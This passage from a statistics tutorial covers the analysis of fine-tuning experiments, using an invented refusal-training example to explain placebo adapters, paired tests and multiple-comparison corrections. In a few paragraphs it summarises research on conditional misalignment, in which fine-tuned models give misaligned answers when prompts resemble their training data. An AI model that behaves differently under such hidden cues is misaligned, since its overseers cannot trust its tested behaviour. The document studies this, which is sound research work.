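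İşcan used a stricter shuffle to build a placebo adapter. The real adapter trained on 1,964 examples, each pairing a programming task and a failed attempt with a report of the error. For the placebo, İşcan rearranged the error reports so that no example kept its own (a derangement). On 40 difficult tasks, with four attempts at each, the real adapter found a program that passed the public tests for 8 tasks, the base model for 8 and the placebo for 10. The correct error reports gave no visible advantage, although İşcan cautions that this does not show the three are equivalent.

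A derangement, which gives every prompt a decision different from its own, would be a mistake for P. X's examples involve only two decisions, so P would learn the opposite of what X learns, answering every disguised harmful request and refusing every harmless look-alike.

A random shuffle avoids this. Suppose X's training data contains 400 disguised harmful requests paired with refusals and 400 harmless look-alikes paired with answers. After a perfectly balanced shuffle, 200 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones are paired with refusals. Half of the prompts keep the correct decision, but refusals no longer indicate whether a prompt is harmful.

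### When the placebo has its own effect

A placebo that still teaches the behaviour makes the real component look weaker than it is. The educational control had this kind of problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data and found significant misalignment when the test prompts contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The control had looked harmless because the original tests had no such cues.

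A model can seem aligned on standard test questions yet give misaligned answers when prompts resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25.0% when an instruction told the model to format its answers as a Python string. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were at most 2.1% without the instruction and 43.3% with it. Researchers should therefore test a placebo on some prompts that resemble its training data before treating it as inert.

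Conversely, a placebo that makes the model less safe makes the real component look better than it is. An adapter trained on neutral data could do this, since training on even ordinary instruction data made models less safe in Fraser and colleagues' study. Suppose a neutral adapter raised R's harmful-compliance rate from 15.94% to 20%. The rate for R+X would then be 8.6 points lower than the placebo's, although adding X lowered R's rate by only 4.56 points.

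P could also cause damage, because in the balanced shuffle it learns to answer 200 disguised harmful requests, which could undo some of what R taught. Comparing R+P with R alone tests for this. On average, R+P answers 0.63 points fewer harmful prompts than R alone, so there is no sign of general damage. But the difference varies a lot between runs. R+P is 4.0 points worse at seed 6 and 3.5 points better at seed 7, so eight runs cannot rule out a modest effect in either direction.

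In a separate experiment that put error reports into the prompt, İşcan found during a pilot that the first placebo removed the programming task as well as the information about the error. Almost any prompt that included the task would have beaten it, so İşcan replaced it with a version that kept the task and removed only the error information.

Damage can also make an arm hard to score. Cacioli tested the confidence-trained models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The model with real targets scored 77.4% and the one with shuffled targets scored 56.1%. The shuffled-target model mostly wrote long explanations, and Cacioli's software could read an answer in only 66 of its responses, compared with 470 of the other model's. The percentages match 364 correct out of 470 and 37 out of 66, so they apparently cover only the readable answers. The shuffled-target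 score therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 68%, and the 66 answers behind it may not be typical of the rest. Cacioli accepts that the comparison is not fully controlled.

### Checks before comparing the arms

**Whether the shuffle worked.** Before training, Cacioli confirmed that the correlation between the real and shuffled targets was below 0.05 in either direction. For P, if a is the number of disguised harmful requests that carry a refusal after the shuffle, the correlation is

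(a − 200) / 200

so 210 refusals instead of 200 would give 0.05. Chance alone produces a correlation at least this large, in one direction or the other, in about 18% of random shuffles. With only 80 prompts of each kind, as in the refusal adapter from *Before Retrieval Begins*, it happens in nearly two thirds of them. The team can reshuffle until the correlation is small enough, provided it sets the limit in advance and does not choose between shuffles by looking at the results.

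Researchers should also count how many targets the shuffle changed, because the real and shuffled targets can have a low correlation even when most of them are the same. Cacioli's preregistered version kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were close to 95%. The real and shuffled adapters scored 0.509 and 0.501. If 95% of the targets are identical, a random shuffle leaves about 90% of the examples with their original target (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), so the two adapters train on almost the same data.

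A difference in response length between training sets can look like an effect of their content. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to sharply reduce the misalignment caused by the first stage, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent cure largely disappeared, and they could make the realigned model misaligned again. They ran the experiment on only one model.

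Adapters trained on the same number of examples can still train on different amounts of text. If X's 400 refusals average 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its 400 answers average 300, its examples contain 132,000 tokens. A neutral adapter with 800 answers of 300 tokens would train on 240,000. P has the same number of refusals and answers as X, so its total should be close. The team still needs to check, because X has no answers to disguised harmful requests, and the new ones obtained for P could be longer or shorter than X's answers to the look-alikes.

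**Whether both adapters learned.** Cacioli's real and shuffled versions reached a similar final training loss, about 0.11, so the placebo had learned its examples about as well as the real adapter. But a low loss does not always mean the model's behaviour has changed. EMERGE also tests whether a model has picked up the behaviour it trained on. Qwen3.8-27B showed no increase in hallucination after training on hallucinated answers, but this check used only 23 questions. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had a limited effect on this model because the adapters reached the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. If neither a real adapter nor a placebo can change a model much, a small difference between them would mean little.

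Using a new shuffle for each seed prevents one unusual arrangement from affecting all eight copies of P. The team should save every arrangement and the random seed that produced it. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) compared rewriting the suspected faulty part of a program with rewriting a randomly chosen part. The random choices depended on values that changed each time the software ran, so other researchers cannot recreate them from the task names. They can recover the choices only because the released files include the chosen parts.

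## Paired tests for small samples

Contrast (c) tests X's lesson using one R+P rate and one R+X rate from each of the eight seeds. The team could treat these as two separate groups of eight numbers, or subtract one rate from the other at each seed and test the eight differences. Both approaches give the same estimated difference, 3.94 points, but different standard errors.

### Why pairing reduces the standard error

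The seed-5 copy of R answers only 12.0% of the prompts, the lowest rate of the eight. The two arms built on it are also low, at 10.5% and 8.5%. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever made that copy unusually cautious. For two arms A and B with n pairs,

variance of the mean difference = (σ²_A + σ²_B − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) / n

where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations across seeds and ρ is the correlation between the arms. An unpaired analysis leaves out the last term in the brackets. In contrast (c) the standard deviations are 3.95 points for R+P and 1.85 for R+X, and the correlation is 0.70, so the two standard errors are

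paired: √[(15.64 + 3.41 − 10.23) / 8] = 1.05 points

unpaired: √[(15.64 + 3.41) / 8] = 1.54 points

Without pairing, the team would need about 17 runs of each arm to get the standard error down to 1.05.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing in a simulated economy where a government learns its own tax policy. Sharma ran versions with and without a universal basic income on the same 22 seeds, and the correlations between their results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income lowered a standard index of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for that change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero.

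Sharma also points out that pairing does not increase variance when the correlation is zero. With very few seeds, it can still widen the confidence interval, because the team has less information for estimating the spread. Eight differences leave 7 degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the spread), whereas two separate groups of eight leave 14, so the paired 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors to either side instead of 2.14. If both arms vary equally, pairing narrows the interval only if the correlation exceeds roughly 0.2 with eight seeds, or roughly 0.6 with three.

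The same formula applies to prompts. Miller recommends paired standard errors whenever two models answer the same questions, and Anthropic reports that the question scores of frontier models typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.7. When the two variances are equal, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at one third, but this looks like an arithmetic slip, since his own formula gives one half.)

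### When a shared seed makes a real pair

In the invented experiment, the two arms in each row share a trained copy of R. The rates for R alone correlate at 0.85 with those for R+X and at 0.76 with those for R+P, so most of the correlation between the two arms probably comes from R. If the team had instead trained each arm from scratch with seed 5, it could not have counted on a similar correlation.

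Chang and colleagues directly compared sharing weights with sharing a seed. Per-prompt failure rates correlated at about 0.98 between models that shared a base model and at about 0.81 between models with different pretraining seeds. To isolate the seed's contribution, they pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed. The new models started from the same initial weights and saw the data in the same order, yet their correlations were much nearer to 0.81 than to 0.98.

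Small differences early in training can explain this. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, except that one weight differed by the smallest amount the computer could store. After three passes through the data, the two copies' accuracies differed by 10.4 percentage points. By the end of training the gap was only about 0.1 points, but across many runs, changing one weight this way produced roughly as much variation in the final scores as changing the whole initialization.

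Fine-tuning is less chaotic than training from scratch because it starts from a trained model. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, altered one slightly and trained both identically. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. But the stability of language models depended on the task, and longer pretraining sometimes reduced it. A shared seed might therefore produce a useful correlation between paired runs in some fine-tuning experiments but not in others.

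Alderete and colleagues found no benefit from pairing. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning over 15 seeds, using the same initialization and batch order for both methods at each seed. The two methods' scores correlated at −0.36, so pairing widened the confidence interval. With only 15 seeds, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.19, so the scores may have been uncorrelated.

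Software can also break an intended pairing. Moumni, Alaoui and Kiouach (2026), in *Silent Reward and Environment Defects in EV Charging Simulation Benchmarks*, audited a simulation in which software agents assign electric cars to charging stations. The agents and the simulated station breakdowns shared one random-number generator, so agents that used more random numbers changed the breakdowns that followed. As a result, all 42 supposedly matched pairs had different breakdown records. A further 56 runs confirmed the fault, though fixing it did not detectably change the result of the comparison. A similar fault could occur in fine-tuning if one arm initializes an extra matrix before the software shuffles the training examples.

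The seed number was also little more than a label in Islam's runs, which varied as much at one seed as across seeds.

Pairing can still be useful if the arms share something other than their starting weights. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory on 30 shared seeds in a maze-like game. The two kinds of network could not start from the same weights because their architectures differed, but they saw the training maps in the same order. They were also tested on the same maps, so a map that was hard for both did not affect the difference.

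Researchers should decide whether to use a paired test based on the experimental design, before they see the results. If the paired runs turn out to be uncorrelated, the test is still valid because the differences remain independent of one another, but it loses some precision. Trying both analyses and reporting the one with the smaller p-value would raise the false-positive rate. The observed correlation is also a poor guide to whether to pair, because with eight seeds, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94.

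### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the ranks of the differences instead of their exact values. The team first ranks the eight differences by size, ignoring their signs.

| Seed | Difference in points | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 8 |

It then adds up the ranks for each sign, which gives 35 for the positive differences and 1 for the single negative one.

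Under the null hypothesis, each difference was equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns of signs. The smaller rank sum is 1 or less in only four of them: all positive, all negative, and the two patterns in which only the smallest difference has the opposite sign from the rest. The exact two-sided p-value is therefore

4 / 256 = 0.0156

This test, which textbooks often describe as testing whether the median difference is zero, does so only if the differences are symmetric, meaning that values equally far above and below the centre are equally likely. Suppose half of all runs favoured X by between 0 and 10 points and the other half favoured P by between 0 and 2 points. The median difference would be zero, but nearly all the largest differences would favour X, so with enough runs the test would reject the null hypothesis.

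Averaging every pair of differences, including each difference with itself, gives 36 averages. The positive rank sum, 35, equals the number of these averages above zero. The test therefore concerns the median of the averages, called the pseudomedian. Here it is 4.1 points, close to the differences' mean of 3.9 and median of 4.25, but the three can be far apart in skewed data.

### Other tests on the same differences

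**The paired t-test** divides the mean difference by its standard error:

t = 3.94 / 1.05 = 3.75

With 7 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.007, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 6.4 points. This tests the mean difference and assumes that the differences are normally distributed. An unpaired t-test on the same sixteen rates gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03, depending on whether it pools the two variances.

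**The sign-flip permutation test** also tests the mean difference but does not assume that the differences follow a bell curve. If it didn't matter which prompts carried the refusals, the labels "R+P" and "R+X" could be swapped at any seed, which would reverse the sign of that seed's difference. The team calculates the mean for all 256 patterns of signs and counts those at least as far from zero as the observed 3.94. There are four, so p is again 0.0156 (4/256). The Wilcoxon test counted the same four patterns, but the two tests can disagree on other data.

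**The sign test** uses only which arm did better in each pair. Seven of the eight differences favour X, and eight fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven with probability 18/256, or 0.070. It tests the median difference without assuming that the differences are distributed symmetrically, but it gives the 7.5-point difference at seed 6 the same weight as the 1.5-point difference at seed 3.

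For contrast (c), the choice of test moves the p-value from 0.007 to 0.070. A single failed run can make the disagreement much worse. *S0 Tuning* (2026) includes ten LoRA runs that should have improved a small model's programming. Eight raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 16.7 points, one had no effect, and one collapsed and lost 44.0 points. These are the p-values for both sets of differences:

| Test | Contrast (c) | LoRA runs in *S0 Tuning* |
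|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.007 | 0.70 |
| Sign-flip permutation | 0.016 | 0.80 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| Sign test | 0.070 | 0.039 |

The results for the LoRA runs conflict because the tests evaluate different hypotheses. The sign test detects that a typical run helped. But the average gain was only 2.1 points, because one collapse cancelled most of the other gains, and neither test of the mean gives evidence that it differs from zero. Someone who can train several models and keep the best might care about the typical run. A company that will train and release only one model should care about the collapse. Researchers need to decide whether they are testing the typical run or the average before looking at the four p-values.

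### The smallest p-value a test can reach

With n pairs there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs. The most extreme result possible is that every difference has the same sign, which happens in two of the patterns. The smallest two-sided p-value for the Wilcoxon, sign-flip and sign tests is therefore

2 / 2ⁿ

| Pairs | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
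| 8 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 0.0020 |

With five seeds, none of these tests can reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if the new method wins on every seed by a huge margin. Islam reports that one fine-tuning method beat another on all three seeds, by 0.28 points on average. An exact test of those three wins would give p = 0.25. Islam described the two methods as equal in accuracy, which was sensible given so small a gap.

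The limit also hides differences in strength. In contrast (a), R+X beats the base model's 41.0% at every seed, by an average of 29.63 points. In contrast (b), it beats R alone at every seed, by an average of 4.56 points. Both have a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0078, the lowest possible with eight pairs. The paired t-test has no such limit and gives about 0.00004 for contrast (b), but that number depends heavily on assuming that the differences follow a bell curve even far out in the tails, where eight runs provide no evidence.

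The limit is a bigger problem for teams that run many tests and need a stricter threshold for each. Moumni and colleagues ran 24 Wilcoxon tests with seven pairs each. The lowest possible p-value was 0.016, but the smallest of the 24 had to be below about 0.002 for any result to count as significant, so no data could have produced a significant result. They say they treat their negative results as insufficient evidence of an effect, not as evidence of no effect.

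### Zeros, ties and approximations

A difference of exactly zero has no sign, so Moumni and colleagues follow the usual convention of dropping zeros before ranking. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) instead keeps the zeros and divides their ranks equally between the two sums, ignoring one zero if their number is odd. Zeros are evidence that the arms are similar, so dropping them discards some support for the null hypothesis. It also leaves fewer pairs, so a team with six pairs and one zero has five usable differences and can no longer get a two-sided p-value below 0.0625.

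Differences of equal size share the average of their ranks. Ties are common when each prompt is worth half a point. In contrast (b), two differences are 3.5, two are 4.5 and two are 5.5, which gives ranks of 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. The team should recount the sign patterns with these shared ranks, because published tables assume there are no ties. Subtracting prompt counts instead of percentages also helps, because a computer can store two equal percentage differences as slightly different numbers and miss the tie.

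For larger samples, researchers often replace the count of patterns with a normal approximation. If T is the smaller rank sum,

z = [T − n(n + 1)/4] / √[n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24]

With five pairs that all favour one arm, T is 0 and the normal approximation gives z = −2.02 and p = 0.043. The exact p-value is 0.0625, which is the smallest a two-sided test can give with five pairs, so the approximation makes the result look significant at the 0.05 level when it cannot be. Some statistical programs switch to the approximation automatically when the data contain zeros or ties. A two-sided Wilcoxon p-value below 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of pairs, suggests that this has happened.

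Demšar's widely used guide also has this problem. Its sign test table, which appears to follow the normal approximation, lists five wins out of five and seven out of eight as significant at the 0.05 level, but the exact p-values are 0.0625 and 0.070. A team that used the table for contrast (c) would report a significant result even though the exact sign test is not significant.

### McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes

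A team with only one run of each arm can still pair the results by prompt. At seed 1, R+P answered 34 of the 200 harmful prompts and R+X answered 24.

| | R+X answered | R+X refused |
|---|---|---|
| R+P answered | 20 | 14 |
| R+P refused | 4 | 162 |

McNemar's test uses only the 18 prompts on which the arms disagree. If the two models were equally likely to be the one that complied, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 4,048/262,144, or 0.0154. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.031.

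The other 182 prompts show how similar the two arms are, but not which is safer. Here the two models' responses correlate at 0.65, which reduces the standard error of the 5.0-point difference from 3.5 points unpaired to 2.1 points paired. An analyst who had only the two overall rates would find no significant difference.

The number of disagreements also sets the smallest p-value the test can reach. Two very safe models might disagree on only five of 10,000 prompts, in which case the exact test could not return a p-value below 0.0625.

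This p-value applies only to the two seed-1 checkpoints. At seed 7, where R+X answered two more prompts than R+P, a split of 8 to 10 would give p = 0.81. Pooling the disagreements from all eight seeds in one McNemar test would be pseudoreplication.

Running the test separately at each seed and counting the significant results would not solve the problem either. If the arms disagree on about 18 prompts each time, only four of the eight seeds would be significant, all in favour of X. A sign test on those four gives p = 0.125, weaker than the 0.070 from all eight. In Demšar's extreme version of this argument, one method beats another on all 1,000 data sets, but none of the differences is significant. Counting only significant wins would discard all of these results, even though 1,000 straight wins are very unlikely to be luck.

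### The dispute over t-tests with very few runs

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test over the paired t-test for three reasons. The t-test assumes that a one-point difference means the same thing on every dataset. With fewer than about 30 differences, it also needs them to be normally distributed, and a sample that small is too small to check this. Finally, it is sensitive to outliers, which can increase the standard error enough to hide a real effect.

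His first reason applies mainly when each pair comes from a different data set, as in the situation he was writing about. One point of accuracy can be trivial on an easy data set and impressive on a hard one. The eight pairs in contrast (c) use the same 200 prompts, so a point always means two prompts. The other two reasons also apply to seeds. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), which compared two ways of training only half of a LoRA adapter, one of eight seeds diverged and scored 0.0%. The average difference was 15.17 points. The paired t interval, from −11.08 to 41.41, included zero, but a bootstrap interval did not. When the researchers reran that seed with the same settings, it scored 75.6%.

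De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated experiments with two to five observations per group, 100,000 times for each condition. When the data followed a bell curve, the false-positive rate stayed at about 5%, even with two observations per group. He saw no objection in principle to using a t-test on samples this small, provided that the expected effect was very large. William Gosset, who published the test under the name "Student", had designed it for small samples and checked it on 750 samples of four measurements each.

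But de Winter also found that the one-sample t-test gave too many false positives on strongly lopsided data. This matters for paired data because a paired t-test is a one-sample t-test on the differences. When he drew three values from a strongly lopsided distribution, the false positive rate was 15.3%, and with 15 values it was still 13.9%. Most small samples missed the distribution's long tail, so their values lay close together on one side of the true mean, which made the result look both large and precise.

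The LoRA runs in *S0 Tuning* show how this could happen. Without the collapsed run, the other nine have an average gain of 7.3 points and a standard deviation of 5.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. If about one run in ten collapses, a team that trained nine models would have a 39% chance of never seeing a collapse and could easily conclude that the method was reliable.

Using ranks does not fix this, because a lopsided distribution also violates the symmetry that the Wilcoxon test needs for a claim about the average. Both tests are safer when the null hypothesis is that the two arms are interchangeable, because the differences are then symmetric even if the rates in each arm are not. That hypothesis is reasonable for X and P if the shuffled decisions made no difference at all. It is less reasonable when one method is prone to collapse and the other is not.

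De Winter's argument against ranks is weaker for paired data. He ranked the values from two independent groups and ran a t-test on the ranks, which gave 9.9% false positives with three values per group. An exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot exceed its stated false-positive rate when its assumptions hold. With eight pairs and a 0.05 cut-off, that rate is 3.9%. His objection that rank tests have too few possible p-values also applies to paired data, and it rules them out below six pairs because the exact tests cannot reach 0.05.

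With three to five pairs, then, a team that wants a p-value has to use the t-test and accept an assumption it cannot check. It should publish every difference and treat a significant result as preliminary. The estimated spread can change drastically with so few runs. In one of Islam's comparisons, the variance of one arm was 71 times that of the other after three runs, but only 1.2 times after six. With six or more pairs, an exact test is a better basis for the decision, though the t interval still shows the range of plausible differences. The disagreement between the tests hardly matters for contrast (c), since the t-test, Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests all give p-values below 0.02.

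### Choosing a test

| Data | Suitable test | What the result is about |
|---|---|---|
| Six or more runs per arm, paired by shared weights | sign-flip permutation, with a t interval | the mean difference between recipes |
| The same, when the sizes of the differences are only roughly comparable | exact Wilcoxon | the pseudomedian difference |
| The same, when only the direction is reliable or the differences are very lopsided | sign test | which arm usually does better |
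| Three to five paired runs | paired t-test | the mean difference, if the differences are roughly normal |
| Several runs per arm that share only a seed number | unpaired t-test that allows unequal variances | the difference between the two means |
| Several runs compared with one fixed figure, as in contrast (a) | any of the paired tests, on each run minus that figure | the recipe against that one model |
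| One run per arm, one yes-or-no result per prompt | exact McNemar | these two checkpoints |
| One run per arm, several answers per prompt | paired standard error on each prompt's average | these two checkpoints |

All of these p-values are two-sided, so they include results that favour either arm. A one-sided test includes only results in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the data agree with the prediction. For contrast (c), the Wilcoxon p-value would fall from 0.0156 to 0.0078. With five pairs, the smallest possible p-value would fall from 0.0625 to 0.031, which makes a one-sided test very tempting for a team with five seeds.

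A one-sided test is legitimate if the team chose the direction before seeing any results and would treat a large effect in the opposite direction as no effect. The second condition is hard to meet in safety research. If R+X had answered more harmful prompts than the placebo at all eight seeds, the team would surely want to report that X made the model less safe, so it should use a two-sided test. A company might meet the condition if it will adopt an adapter only when it lowers harmful compliance and discard it otherwise. It should still write down the direction and the cut-off before training starts. Many researchers use a cut-off of 0.025 for one-sided tests, so that choosing a one-sided test does not make it easier to claim an improvement.

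## Correcting for several comparisons

Contrast (c) has a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.0156, but the team also tests three other contrasts on the same runs, and each test is another chance of a false positive. With enough tests, at least one result will probably be significant even if none of the training made a difference.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose that m null hypotheses are all true and the tests are independent. Each test at the 0.05 level avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, so

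P(at least one false positive) = 1 − 0.95^m

| Tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 18 | 60% |
| 28 | 76% |

This probability is the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests that the researchers consider together.

Tests in one experiment are rarely independent. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering 400 shared questions. Comparing all six pairs at the 0.05 level gave at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations, whereas the formula for independent tests predicts 26.5%. Each model belongs to three of the six pairs, so one lucky score can produce several false positives at once, which concentrates them in fewer simulations.

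The four contrasts in the invented experiment overlap in a similar way. The exact Wilcoxon test is also slightly stricter than its nominal 5% level, with a false-positive rate of 3.9% for eight pairs. However much the contrasts overlap, the family-wise rate for the four tests cannot exceed 4 × 3.9%, or about 16%.

### Bonferroni

That last calculation uses the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The Bonferroni correction applies it in reverse, testing each of m hypotheses at 0.05/m. If m₀ of the null hypotheses are true, then

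P(at least one false positive) ≤ m₀ × 0.05/m ≤ 0.05

The Bonferroni correction works however the tests depend on one another. If two tests each have a 5% false-positive rate and never produce false positives together, the chance of at least one false positive is 10%. If they are independent, it is 9.75%, and if they always produce false positives together, it is 5%. Overlap can only lower this chance, so halving the cut-off for each test always keeps it at or below 5%. When tests overlap heavily, though, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary and misses more real effects. In Mandujano Reyes's simulation, it reduced the family-wise rate to 4.2%.

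An equivalent method is to multiply each p-value by m, capping the product at 1, and compare this adjusted p-value with 0.05.

### Holm

Holm's procedure starts with the Bonferroni cut-off and relaxes it after each success:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger, stop, because nothing is significant.
3. Otherwise, reject that null hypothesis and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
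4. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off. That result and all the remaining ones are not significant.

The relaxed cut-offs still keep the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05. Suppose m₀ of the null hypotheses are true. Until the procedure rejects one of these, at least m₀ hypotheses remain, so the cut-off is at most 0.05/m₀. The first false rejection therefore requires at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses to have a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most 0.05.

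Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the procedure controls the familywise error rate for any combination of true hypotheses. Like Bonferroni, it needs no assumption about how the tests are related. It rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, and sometimes more. Bonferroni is still easier to explain and to turn into confidence intervals.

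### Benjamini-Hochberg

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a different target in 1995. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results that researchers call significant, counted as zero when there are none. To keep it at or below 5%, researchers sort the p-values and find the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

They then reject the null hypotheses with ranks 1 to k, even if some of those p-values missed their own cut-offs.

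Suppose a team compares two adapters on 100 categories of harmful request and finds 20 significant differences using Benjamini-Hochberg. It should expect about one in 20 such findings to be false, without knowing which. Holm would probably produce fewer findings, but it limits the chance of any false findings to 5%. A team looking for categories to investigate may prefer the longer list. If every finding will become a separate claim in the abstract, Holm is the better choice.

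The Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off depends on how many small p-values there are. In the earlier drawer with 10 loaded coins out of 1,000, the procedure would typically flag none as loaded. In the drawer with 500 loaded coins, it would flag the roughly 175 that landed on the same face all ten times, and only about one of those would be fair.

This adaptation also lets researchers make a weak result look stronger by adding comparisons that they are sure will have small p-values. For example, in a family containing only (c) and (d), the adjusted p-value for (c) is 0.031. Adding (a) and (b), which both have smaller p-values, lowers it to 0.021. Under Holm, adding tests never lowers an adjusted p-value.

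The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg, unlike the one for Holm, requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. This condition is doubtful for (c) and (d), because a high rate for R+P increases one difference and decreases the other. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg that allows any kind of dependence multiplies the adjusted p-values by 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For four tests the factor is 2.08, which would raise the adjusted p-value of 0.021 to 0.043.

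### The four contrasts

These are the Wilcoxon p-values from the eight seeds, before and after each correction:

| Contrast | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) base against R+X | 0.0078 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| (b) R alone against R+X | 0.0078 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| (c) R+P against R+X | 0.0156 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| (d) R alone against R+P | 0.547 | 1 | 0.547 | 0.547 |

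Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by 4, which puts (c) above 0.05. Holm multiplies the sorted values by 4, 3, 2 and 1, and raises any result that would otherwise be smaller than the one before it. By the time it reaches (c), two hypotheses are left, so the calculation is

2 × 0.0156 = 0.031

and (c) is significant.

Hommel (1988) gives another justification for this. For each group of null hypotheses that includes (c), a Bonferroni test checks the assumption that all k hypotheses in the group are true, and rejects it if their smallest p-value is at or below 0.05/k. There are eight such groups, and Holm's procedure rejects (c) only when the test rejects all eight. The test rejects all eight here. The closest results are a tie between the pair (c) and (d), where the smallest p-value is 0.0156 and the threshold is 0.025, and the group of all four contrasts, where they are 0.0078 and 0.0125.

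A team that tried Bonferroni first, saw (c) fail and then switched to Holm would not have raised its error rate above 5%. Holm rejects every hypothesis that Bonferroni rejects, so trying both and keeping the better result is the same as using Holm from the start. The team should still have chosen Holm in advance, if only so that readers don't suspect it of picking the method to suit the result.

### Fixing the family before the results

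Suppose the team kept Bonferroni but excluded (d) from the family because it was only a check on the placebo. With three contrasts, the adjusted p-value for (c) is 3 × 0.0156 = 0.047, so (c) becomes significant.

The team could reasonably leave out (d), but only if it decided to do so before seeing the results. If (d) had produced a p-value of 0.01, the team would surely have reported that the placebo changed the model's behaviour. Removing (d) because its p-value was 0.547 makes the family of tests depend on the results. A team that removed non-significant tests until only one significant result remained would have a family of one and apply no correction.

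The choice of family can matter more than the choice of correction:

| Family declared in advance | Tests | Bonferroni p for (c) | Holm p for (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (c) alone | 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| (b), (c) and (d) | 3 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| all four contrasts | 4 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| all four, for both harmful compliance and over-refusal | 8 | 0.125 | at least 0.0625 |

No result in the last row could be significant under either correction, because the smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value with eight pairs is 0.0078, and eight times that is 0.0625. A team that wants to treat eight tests equally needs more runs or a different test.

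It can avoid this by dividing its tests into three groups before training starts.

**Primary contrasts** are those on which the main conclusion depends. One check is whether the team would announce the result as a finding if no other contrast were significant. If the paper's claim is that X's correct pairing of refusals with prompts lowers harmful compliance, (c) could be the only primary contrast. Contrast (a) shows that the training as a whole worked, which is not in doubt after a drop from 41.0% to 11.4%.

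Secondary outcomes, such as over-refusal or general ability, can form their own family if the paper presents them as secondary. The team can also test its hypotheses in a fixed order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first non-significant result. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% because any false positive requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the sequence, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the order (a), (b), (c), (d), the first three would pass with their raw p-values, but if (d) came first, the team would have to stop immediately. The team must therefore choose the order before seeing the results.

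**Exploratory analyses** are those the team thinks of later, such as whether X works better on role-play prompts than on hypothetical scenarios. The team should label these analyses as exploratory and say how many it ran. It can then test the most interesting finding on new runs, as the only test in a new family.

Correction is needed when any one of several significant results would be enough to support a claim, but not when the claim requires all of them to be significant. If the team will credit X only when both (b) and (c) are significant at the 5% level, a false claim requires rejecting at least one true null hypothesis, and the chance of rejecting that hypothesis is at most 5%.

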